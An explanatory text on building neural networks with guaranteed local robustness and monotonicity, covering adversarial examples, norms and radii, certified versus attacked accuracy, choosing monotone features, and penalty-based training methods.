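# Designing neural networks with guaranteed local robustness and monotonicity

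## What a guarantee about a network's local behaviour is

A guarantee about a neural network's local behaviour is a mathematical statement that holds at every point of a chosen region of inputs. A Lipschitz guarantee limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. A monotonicity guarantee ensures that the output never falls when a particular input rises. An engineer might want a Lipschitz guarantee for an image classifier, because slight noise should not change its answer, and a monotonicity guarantee for a model of house prices, because an extra square metre should not lower the predicted price of an otherwise identical house. Testing cannot establish either property, because it can check only finitely many of the infinitely many points in a region.

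### What fitting a network leaves open

A neural network alternates between two operations. An affine map takes a list of numbers x and returns Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. A nonlinear activation function then transforms each resulting number separately. A very common choice is ReLU, the function max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes training as a search for weights that make a loss small. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired output on each training example, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss.

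A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Below x = 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the left-hand unit is on, so the output rises with slope 2 and reaches 2 at x = 1. Above 1 both units are on, so the slope is 2 − 3 = −1 and the output falls, passing 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 3.

Suppose the training data consists of two examples, "0 gives 0" and "1 gives 2". The toy network fits both perfectly, but so does ReLU(2x) + c·ReLU(x − 1) for every number c, because the second unit outputs zero at both examples. At x = 2 that function equals 4 + c, which can be any number. The training loss is zero for every c, so it can't be used to choose between them.

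The same is true of larger networks. Petersen and Zech prove that a network with one hidden layer of n units can pass exactly through any n + 1 points, for almost every activation function in use. Suppose an architecture can fit more points than the training set contains. Then for any new input, even one directly between two training examples, and any output value, some network with that architecture fits the training data perfectly and produces that value at the new input. In practice, training tends to find sensible functions, but this is an observation about average behaviour and doesn't rule out bad exceptions.

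Two groups found such exceptions independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a 2013 conference, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors, including neural networks. They noted that training hardly constrains a classifier's score in regions where data are scarce. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in image classifiers. They introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that differ imperceptibly from a correctly classified input but are misclassified.

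One of their networks classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 0% on the training set and 1.64% on the test set. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused an error rate of only 5%. Testing with random noise, the obvious way to check stability, would therefore have made this network look almost entirely stable.

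### Measuring change

Whether a change is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. The two can differ enormously in high dimensions, so a radius is nearly useless unless the norm is also stated. For example, the digit images have 784 pixels, and shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in ℓ2.

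With a norm fixed, the Lipschitz constant of f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs, or in symbols the supremum of

|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of different inputs. A function whose constant is at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz and amplifies no change. The constant depends on the norm: for x₁ + x₂ it is √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. The toy network has a single input, so the two norms agree, and its Lipschitz constant is 2, the steepest of its slopes in absolute size.

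A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that considering only this non-decreasing case loses no generality, because flipping the sign of an input turns a decreasing relation into an increasing one. Most applications call for a partially monotone function, which is monotone in some inputs and unconstrained in the rest. For example, a predicted house price might have to rise with floor area but depend on the year of construction in any way that fits the data. The toy network is monotone only up to x = 1.

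Constraints of this kind partly determine the outputs that the training loss leaves undetermined. If a network fits the two earlier examples and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2, its output at x = 0.5 must be exactly 1, because it can rise by at most 1 from its value of 0 at x = 0 and must still reach 2 at x = 1. At x = 2 the output must lie between 0 and 4. This range is wide, but without the constraint the output there could take any value.

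A classifier network computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The chosen class jumps at a decision boundary, so no classifier that ever changes its answer can be Lipschitz, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The scores can be Lipschitz, so the bound has to apply to them instead. The gap between the highest score and the next is the margin. A known Lipschitz constant can be used with the margin to calculate a radius within which the answer cannot change, but the margin alone does not guarantee one. On one photograph, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, and it fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07.

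### Where the property has to hold

A guarantee consists of a property and a region of inputs over which it holds. In image classification the region is usually a ball containing every input within radius ε of a given image. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines local robustness this way, requiring the correct class to keep the highest score throughout an ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube. A general box gives each input its own range, such as a temperature from 15 to 25 degrees and a pressure from 1 to 3 bar, which suits a machine with known operating limits. A polytope is any region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so it can also express conditions that link inputs, such as "debt no larger than income". The region can also be all of input space, which is the most demanding choice.

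A Lipschitz bound or a monotonicity property that holds everywhere also holds in every smaller region, because both are conditions on all pairs of inputs and a smaller region contains only some of those pairs. A property that holds in one region may not hold in a larger one. For example, the toy network is monotone on the interval from 0 to 1 but not on the interval from 0 to 2, and it is 1-Lipschitz above x = 1 but not overall.

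Requiring the property everywhere is therefore the safe choice, and often the easiest to build, but it makes the model less accurate wherever the true relation lacks the property. Suppose the toy function is the true relation and the model must be monotone from 0 to 2. The true function falls from 2 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2, but the model cannot fall, so it must be off by at least 0.5 at one of those two points. Requiring a 1-Lipschitz model forces an error of the same size at x = 0 or x = 1, because the true function rises by 2 between them and the model can rise by at most 1. More data or training cannot remove these errors. If the application needs monotonicity only up to x = 1, the designer could have avoided the first error by requiring it only there.

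A global statement can be needlessly weak even when the network is unchanged. Around x = 2 the toy network changes at rate 1, but a calculation that uses the global constant has to allow for rate 2. The gap can be much larger in deep networks. Petersen and Zech give a standard bound on the Lipschitz constant that is computed from the size of the weights and grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the actual slopes near a given input may be far smaller.

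### Encouraging, building in, proving

The easiest way to get a property is to encourage it during training, by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network violates it at a sampled point. This is a soft constraint. Sartor and colleagues observe that such penalties usually act on samples from the dataset, so the property struggles to extend to inputs unlike the training data. The toy network has a slope of 2 at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so a monotonicity penalty computed at those points is zero, even though the output falls beyond 1. Adversarial training is also a soft constraint. It looks for a harmful change to each training example and trains on the altered version, which often makes a network much harder to fool but doesn't prove anything about it.

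A designer can instead build the property in, so that it holds for every setting of the weights. In a network of the toy's shape, a·ReLU(2x) + b·ReLU(x − 1), requiring a and b to be non-negative guarantees monotonicity both before and after training. But such rules tend to exclude too much. For example, ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) is monotone, since it rises to 2 and then stays flat, but the rule excludes it because one weight is negative.

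The remaining option is to leave training unchanged and prove the property for the finished weights. For the toy network, this is the slope calculation given earlier. Its two units have four combinations of on and off, called activation patterns, but one is impossible because no x is both below 0 and above 1. Checking the other three is enough to decide whether the property holds. A network with n units may have as many as 2ⁿ patterns, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them. Many verifiers therefore compute bounds that are valid but loose. Such a verifier may fail to prove a property that the network has, in which case it returns "unknown".

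A hard constraint is a property guaranteed by construction or by proof. A soft constraint gives no such guarantee, but the right kind of penalty can make a later proof more likely to succeed. Adversarial training is a poor choice for that purpose because it generally yields networks that are difficult to certify, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Brau and colleagues stress that how hard a network is to fool is separate from how easy it is to certify. For example, a linear classifier is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives an input's distance to the decision boundary, but the certificate is of little use if that distance is tiny.

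### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share that it gets right and for which a particular attack, searching within radius ε, finds no change that produces a wrong answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a proof rules out any such change. (A proof alone shows that an answer is stable, which a wrong answer can be too.)

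The toy network becomes a classifier if it outputs "A" when f(x) is above 1 and "B" otherwise. Its decision boundaries are then at x = 0.5 and x = 2. The example uses five test inputs and a radius of 0.7. The attack follows the slope at its starting point, as gradient-based attacks do. The certificate uses only the Lipschitz constant of 2, which guarantees that a score at distance m from the threshold cannot cross it unless the input moves by at least m/2.

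| Input | True class | f(x) | Correct | Survives the attack | Truly robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.4 | no | no | no | no |
| 1.1 | A | 1.9 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1.25 | A | 1.75 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1.5 | A | 1.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | B | −1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack is 60%, and certified robust accuracy is 20%. The share of inputs that are both correct and truly robust is 40%. The input 1.1 shows how an attack can miss a failure. The score falls to the right of this input, so the attack moves right and stops at 1.8, where the score is still 1.2. A move left to 0.4 would have changed the answer. The input 1.25 shows the opposite error. No change of up to 0.7 alters its answer, but the global constant is too crude to prove this. An exact verifier would certify the input, so certified accuracy depends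 on the method of proof as well as the network.

The true robust accuracy always lies between certified accuracy, which a sharper proof can only raise, and accuracy under attack, which a stronger attack can only lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that robustness measured by attacks can fail under a stronger attack, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative. For somebody who must rely on the network, a missed attack is worse than an overcautious certificate, because the missed attack creates false confidence while the certificate wastes some performance.

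Robustness also tends to lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the robust models reached between 50% and 84% clean accuracy, against a reference of 93.58%. Under a standard suite of attacks, they reached between 26% and 64%. A substantial loss remained when the models compared had the same architecture. None of these figures is certified. For certified training, Kaulen and colleagues found that the balance between clean and certified accuracy depends heavily on a method's parameter settings. They argue for comparing methods over the whole range of possible balances, because a single pair of numbers can make either of two methods look better.

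## Choosing the property, the inputs it covers and its size

A proof can show that a network meets a written requirement, but the requirement itself can be wrong. Suppose the true class changes at the toy classifier's boundaries, x = 0.5 and x = 2. The input 1.25 lies in the middle of class A, 0.75 from each boundary. If a designer requires a constant answer within radius 1 of that input, a network that classifies 1.25 correctly must answer "A" everywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. It is then wrong between 0.25 and 0.5 and between 2 and 2.25, and a certificate that it meets the requirement would prove that it makes those errors.

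The designer should settle the requirement before building the network, because the architecture and the training both depend on it. A robustness requirement specifies a norm, a radius and the inputs around which the answer must stay constant. A monotonicity requirement specifies the features, whether the output must never fall or never rise as each one increases, and the ranges over which this must hold.

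### Norm and radius

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and each step is called a grey level. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 36/255 means 36 levels. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) describe 36/255 as a common ℓ2 radius and use it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Spread evenly, the permitted change is 36/√3072 = 0.65 of a level per value, which is less than the smallest step the file can store. An ℓ2 radius of 1 is about seven times larger, but on a 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet it covers 150,528 values, so the evenly spread change is about the same, at 255/√150528 = 0.66 of a level per value.

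An attacker can put the whole change into one value. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36 levels, and the ImageNet radius allows one value to go from 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows all 3,072 values to change by 8 levels at once. That change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. But the ℓ∞ limit excludes the 36-level change to one value, so neither region contains the other. A certificate at ℓ2 radius 36/255 implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a radius of only 0.65 of a level.

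The norm should suit the expected disturbance. If each of several gauges is accurate to within a known tolerance, ℓ∞ describes the error well once the readings are scaled by their tolerances. Without scaling, a single radius over ages and incomes would treat one year and one dollar as equal changes. ℓ2 is more natural when the total size of the noise is limited. Neither norm describes movement, because sliding a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel changes values along its edges by almost the whole range, although the digit looks the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, so a designer who expects a camera to move must add that to the requirement separately.

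### How far apart the classes lie

If two images with different labels are less than twice the radius apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can label every point in both correctly. Such overlaps would explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table converts their results to grey levels.

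| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Largest radius without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25.5 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 examples: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, had a similar handful of bad examples.

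Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier both accurate and robust exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Their proof uses a classifier that scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An unaltered image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. Yang and colleagues also argue that the classes overlap in an earlier theoretical example by Tsipras and colleagues, which had seemed to show that accuracy and robustness must conflict, and that its result applies only to radii at least as large as the distance between the class averages.

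The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Its accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points lower on the test images than on the training images.

One explanation, from Prach and Lampert, is that robust classification can need far more data. In their constructed example, every number in an input except the last is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination. The last number is tiny, and its sign gives the class. An ordinary classifier can use that sign and always be right. A robust classifier cannot, because a tiny change erases the sign, so it must depend on the rule, which the training examples show only for the combinations they contain. Inputs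 of different classes are at least 2 apart, and the rule is a perfect robust classifier. Yet with 50,000 training examples, inputs of 23 numbers are enough to keep every learning method below 51% robust accuracy, averaged over the possible rules.

CIFAR-10 seems to have a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. Much of the useful information is therefore in patterns so faint that a small perturbation can hide them. Doubling the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%. The 1-Lipschitz networks they tested could fit the training images robustly, so a lack of flexibility was not the obstacle. On this evidence, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes mainly from limited data, so a designer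 who can collect more may be able to reduce it.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in a dataset, so half the smallest distance is an upper limit on a sensible radius, and the real limit may be much lower. Suppose the toy classifier's training inputs are −1, 1.25 and 4. The nearest two with different labels are 2.25 apart, so a distance check would accept any radius up to 1.125, although the true class changes at a distance of only 0.75 from the middle input.

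Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the test digit towards that match as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

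At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the automatic changes succeeded on 21% of the digits and the manual ones on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. A radius of 0.4 lets a white stroke darken to 0.6 and a black background lighten to 0.4, so the contrast between them can fall from 1 to 0.2. A radius of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, below the 94 that the distance check allows.

They also tested a network that was proved to give the correct test label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 around 87% of test images. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labellers' answer only 63% of the time. On the manually altered digits, it matched their answer 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the property required the original label even for images that people read as a different digit.

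Ordinary test accuracy doesn't expose this fault. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set may contain none of the images on which an overly stable network fails. A better norm can't entirely remove the problem either. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would make nearest-neighbour lookup a perfect classifier, so finding such a distance is as hard as solving the task. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird recognisable.

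The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 also appears too large for some images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that its best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The study classed 727 as invalid, because at most one of the four gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. It estimated average human accuracy at this radius at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right. Three labellers from the research team are weak evidence for an exact figure. Still, 727 doubtful images at 8 levels make it hard to treat the distance check's limit of 27 levels as a safe radius.

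Ambiguity can matter at even smaller radii. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues inspected a verifier's counterexamples, which are altered inputs within the radius that the network classifies differently from the original. For one MNIST network at radius 0.03, their counts imply that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11%, although the paper gives 12.86%) were not real errors, because the network's new answer was a fair reading of the altered digit. For a CIFAR-10 network, the count was 35 of 615.

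Afzal and colleagues propose a requirement that accepts a set of labels. Nine other classifiers label the original digit, and any label that at least three of them choose is allowed throughout the ball. This reduced the share of false alarms to 3%, but it also allows any mistake that at least three of the nine classifiers share.

A designer can test a proposed radius as Tramèr and colleagues did, by altering sample inputs towards other classes within that radius and asking people to label the results without seeing the originals. The alterations should include some made by hand, because at radius 0.4 their automatic search found far fewer label changes than a person with an image editor did. If the labels change, the radius is too large for those inputs, even if other papers use it.

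### Which features should be monotone

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, write partial monotonicity as a condition over a box. With a for the values of the monotone features and b for the rest, the requirement is

f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) whenever every entry of a is at most the matching entry of a′,

for all values in the box. The features in b stay fixed, and this is easy to forget when choosing a direction. Larger houses tend to have more bedrooms and higher prices, but adding a bedroom without adding floor area makes the rooms smaller and may lower the price. A rising trend in the data is therefore not enough to justify a monotone constraint.

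Designers often justify monotonicity constraints on grounds of fairness. Liu and colleagues give the example of an admissions model that prefers one student to an otherwise identical student with a higher score. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) treats monotone constraints as the way to ensure fairness in credit scoring. A designer may also want to add knowledge that the data show only weakly, but Liu and colleagues note that this can improve accuracy only if the direction of the constraint is correct.

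Researchers leave most features unconstrained in the standard benchmarks. Sartor and colleagues list 4 monotone features out of 13 in COMPAS, which concerns reoffending by criminal defendants, 5 of 28 in Loan Defaulter and 8 of 280 in Blog Feedback. In AutoMPG, a dataset on cars' fuel economy, 3 of 7 features are monotone, all decreasing. Researchers tend to reuse earlier choices to keep their scores comparable, so a feature's place on such a list is not evidence that its direction is true. For example, *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) follows earlier experiments as closely as possible and describes the chosen features as having a "monotonic inductive bias", meaning an assumption built into the model.

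Some requirements compare two features. For COMPAS, *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) also requires that felonies count for at least as much as misdemeanours, which are less serious offences. Separate monotonicity constraints on the two features do not ensure this. For example, a risk score that adds one point per felony and two per misdemeanour rises with both counts, but it falls if a felony replaces a misdemeanour.

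### A direction that the data contradict

A requirement that seems safe, such as that asthma never lowers a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of death, can contradict the data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a 1990s project to identify low-risk pneumonia patients who could be treated at home. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma died less often than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have removed the treatment that was protecting them.

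Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and all of them receive intensive care. Of these patients, 8% die, compared with 11% of the others. An unconstrained model with asthma as its only input therefore predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, although 20% of them would die without intensive care. If a designer uses these data to choose the direction of a monotonicity constraint, the model is guaranteed never to predict a higher risk because of asthma, which could be dangerous if the predictions are used to decide who needs intensive care.

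Requiring the predicted risk to be at least as high with asthma as without it only partly fixes the problem. The least-squares fit under this constraint gives both groups the same prediction, 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 11% = 10.7%. The ranking is no longer reversed, but the prediction for a patient with asthma who is sent home is still only about half the true risk of 20%. The constraint doesn't make it possible to learn that risk, because no patient in the data went untreated. The constrained model would also score slightly worse on test patients from the same hospitals, so anyone choosing by test score would pick the dangerous, unconstrained model.

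The right direction depends on what the model should predict. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) points out that risk models contain hidden assumptions about the treatment patients will receive. In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana judged the learned pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants the risk under usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the risk without admission. The requirement should therefore state the outcome and the assumed treatment before setting a direction for any feature.

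Caruana and colleagues suspected that the same problem affected chest pain and chronic lung disease, which also appeared to lower the risk. They found a different problem in the heart-rate column, where 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0. A zero meant that the rate was normal or had not been measured, while real rates of 10 to 30 carried a high risk. A constraint on that column would have treated healthy patients as if they had the lowest heart rates.

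## Encouraging the property with penalties during training

The cheapest way to pursue a requirement is to leave the architecture alone and add a term to the loss. Training then minimises

data loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures how badly the network violates the requirement, and the number λ sets the cost of a violation relative to an error on the data. This works with almost any network that gradient descent can train, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. The constraint is soft, however, so the finished network may still violate the requirement.

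### Penalising steep slopes

For a Lipschitz requirement, the penalty acts on the gradient ∇f(x), the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input. If the target constant is K, one common form is the average over sampled points of

max(0, ‖∇f(x)‖ − K)².

Each training step computes the outputs and their gradients with respect to the inputs, then averages the square of the amount by which each gradient's size exceeds K. It then differentiates the total loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them. The measure of gradient size must match the norm used in the requirement. For ℓ2 changes, it is the gradient's ordinary length, and for ℓ∞ changes, it is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The function x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (1, 1), which gives the constants √2 and 2 found earlier.

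Suppose K is 1 and training samples the toy network's slope at −1, 1.5 and 4. The slopes there are 0, −1 and −1, so the penalty is zero, even though the slope between 0 and 1 is 2. A ReLU network's slope can jump whenever a unit switches on or off, so a small slope at one point doesn't limit the slope nearby. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, note that training with such penalties is often easy but doesn't provably enforce a Lipschitz constraint.

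### Pulling weight matrices towards orthogonality

A penalty on the weights themselves needs no sampled inputs. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1, and an affine layer's constant in ℓ2 is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, the largest of its singular values. (The singular values are the factors by which W stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions.) Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, therefore use the penalty

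R(W) = (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, so that every singular value is 1.

The gradient of R is 2βW(WᵀW − I). A gradient step with learning rate α is therefore

W ← W + 2αβ·W(I − WᵀW).

With α = β = ½ this becomes W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Brau and colleagues point out that this is exactly one step of Björck–Bowie orthogonalisation, a 1971 algorithm that approaches the nearest orthogonal matrix by repeating the step. Each step replaces every singular value σ with (3σ − σ³)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999.

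A few steps still don't guarantee a bound. A full-size step brings any singular value between 0 and 2 to at most 1, but it turns a singular value of 3 into a stretch of 9, and the penalty alone doesn't keep the weights in the safe range. Each step on the data loss also moves W away from orthogonality again. Repeating the orthogonalisation until it converges after every such step would be expensive, so Cisse and colleagues take only one small step each time:

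W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

Here β is the whole step size, and a value of ½ would reproduce the Björck–Bowie iteration. Cisse and colleagues used 0.0003 on CIFAR-10. With that value, one step lowers a singular value of 1.2 only to 1.1998, and 50 steps raise one of 0.5 only to 0.506.

The small steps add up over training, which took about 78,000 of them on CIFAR-10. Cisse and colleagues found the resulting singular values tightly concentrated around 1. But slight excesses multiply from layer to layer, so twenty layers that each have a spectral norm of 1.05 could together amplify a change by a factor of 2.65. Anil and colleagues found matrices far from orthogonal in their MNIST experiments, and they warn that the risk is greatest when training stops early. A designer who needs an exact bound can instead build the constraint into the layers or the optimiser, so that no layer's spectral norm exceeds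 1.

As a soft constraint, the method helped somewhat. On CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 95.6% to 96.3%. Under an attack that changed each image by about 1% of its ℓ2 length, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.8%, while an ordinary network with adversarial training reached 86.8% under the same attack. With changes of about 2.2%, the Parseval network scored 69.1%, the ordinary network 67.2%, and the adversarially trained network 84.9%. The attack took only a single step along the slope at the original image, so the accuracies under attack may overstate the true robustness.

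### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training changes the data loss instead of adding a separate penalty. It aims to choose the weights θ that minimise the average over the training examples of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y),

where ℓ is the loss, y is the correct label and δ is a change to the input. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful change within the radius, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce it.

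Computing that maximum exactly is usually too hard, so training approximates it with an attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a standard version for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 grey levels. Each step of the attack moves every colour value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any value more than 8 levels from its original back within that limit. After ten steps, the network trains on the altered image.

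The attack can miss the worst change, as it did for the toy input 1.1, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues stress that training minimises this lower bound. The worst-case loss can still be large. Even if the attack always found the worst change, the result would cover only the training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls significantly as training continues.

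Adversarial training is closely related to the gradient penalty. For a small radius ε, the loss changes almost linearly, so its largest increase is about ε times the size of its gradient. Anil and colleagues describe adversarial training as approximate gradient regularisation that makes the function Lipschitz locally around the training data.

It has nevertheless produced large improvements in measured robustness, though none of the figures below is certified. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% as the state of the art for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, from a model published in 2023, but the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024. The models that *VanillaBench* compares at this radius have 27% to 64% accuracy under attack and 82% to 94% clean accuracy.

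### Penalising falls

For monotonicity, the penalty acts only on slopes with the wrong sign. At each sampled point x it adds up

max(0, −∂f/∂xⱼ(x))

over the features j that should be monotone. For the toy network sampled at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, every term is max(0, −2) = 0. Increasing λ doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is still zero. One more sample at 1.5, where the slope is −1, would expose the fall beyond x = 1.

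When several features should be monotone, a penalty that adds their slopes together before checking the sign can miss violations. The penalty is written this way in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019). For example, the slopes of 2x₁ − x₂ add up to 1, so the function incurs no penalty even though it falls as x₂ rises. *WTNN* (2025), which adapts the penalty to survival analysis (predicting the time until an event such as a vehicle's failure), avoids this problem by checking each slope separately.

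The weight λ matters most when the data contradict the requirement. Suppose the toy network's training data map 0 to 0, 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, the loss is the sum of squared errors, and the penalty acts on the slope at 1.5. If gradient descent adjusts only the two output weights, the loss plus λ times the penalty is smallest when the slope between 1 and 2 is λ − 1, for λ up to 1. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the fall between 1 and 2, and λ = 1 removes it but leaves an error of 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = 2.

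Squaring the penalty changes the best slope to −1/(1 + 2λ), which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. With λ = 10, the slope is about −0.05. A designer can correct for the negative slope by penalising any slope below a small positive target. With a target of 0.1 and the same λ, the slope becomes about +0.05.

Too much weight on the penalty can make the network's output nearly flat, because a flat function is monotone and has zero penalty. Gupta and colleagues saw this when they trained more often on the penalty than on the data, and they call the choice of weights an open problem. Du, Ross and colleagues, in *Controlled Direct Effect Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the angle between gradients instead of the slope, partly so that training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the network's gradient.

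### Violations away from the training data

Gupta and colleagues measured monotonicity beyond the points where they had applied the penalty. For each example, they varied one feature from its lowest to its highest value in the training data, holding the others fixed, and checked whether the prediction ever moved in the wrong direction. They compared the penalty with a deep lattice network, which is monotone by construction. The Adult dataset is about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the airline dataset is about purchases of extras such as baggage. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

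| Dataset and method | AUC | Examples with no violation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, penalty | 0.908 | 85.6% | 338 s |
| Adult, lattice | 0.917 | 100% | 5,586 s |
| Airline, penalty | 0.722 | 98.5% | 1,375 s |
| Airline, lattice | 0.708 | 100% | 7,770 s |

On the Adult dataset, the penalty left a monotonicity violation for about one person in seven. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the violations reflect real patterns, because the correlation between education and income is only 0.33. That is weak evidence, since a noisy but steadily rising relation would also produce a low correlation. The penalty's advantage in training time is also less clear than it looks, because a smaller lattice network reached an AUC of 0.709 on the airline data in 277 seconds, about a fifth of the penalty's training time.

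An obvious improvement is to apply the penalty at more points. These need no labels, because the penalty depends only on the network's slopes. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026), which concerns a related kind of monotonicity in models of competing decision-makers, samples the extra points from the smallest box that contains the training data. *GC-ART* (2026) uses an even grid of 32 points to keep a brightness-adjustment curve from falling, and notes that this doesn't guarantee monotonicity everywhere. A grid is practical for a curve with one input, but using 32 points per feature for the 13 features of COMPAS would require 32¹³ points, or about 4 × 10¹⁹.

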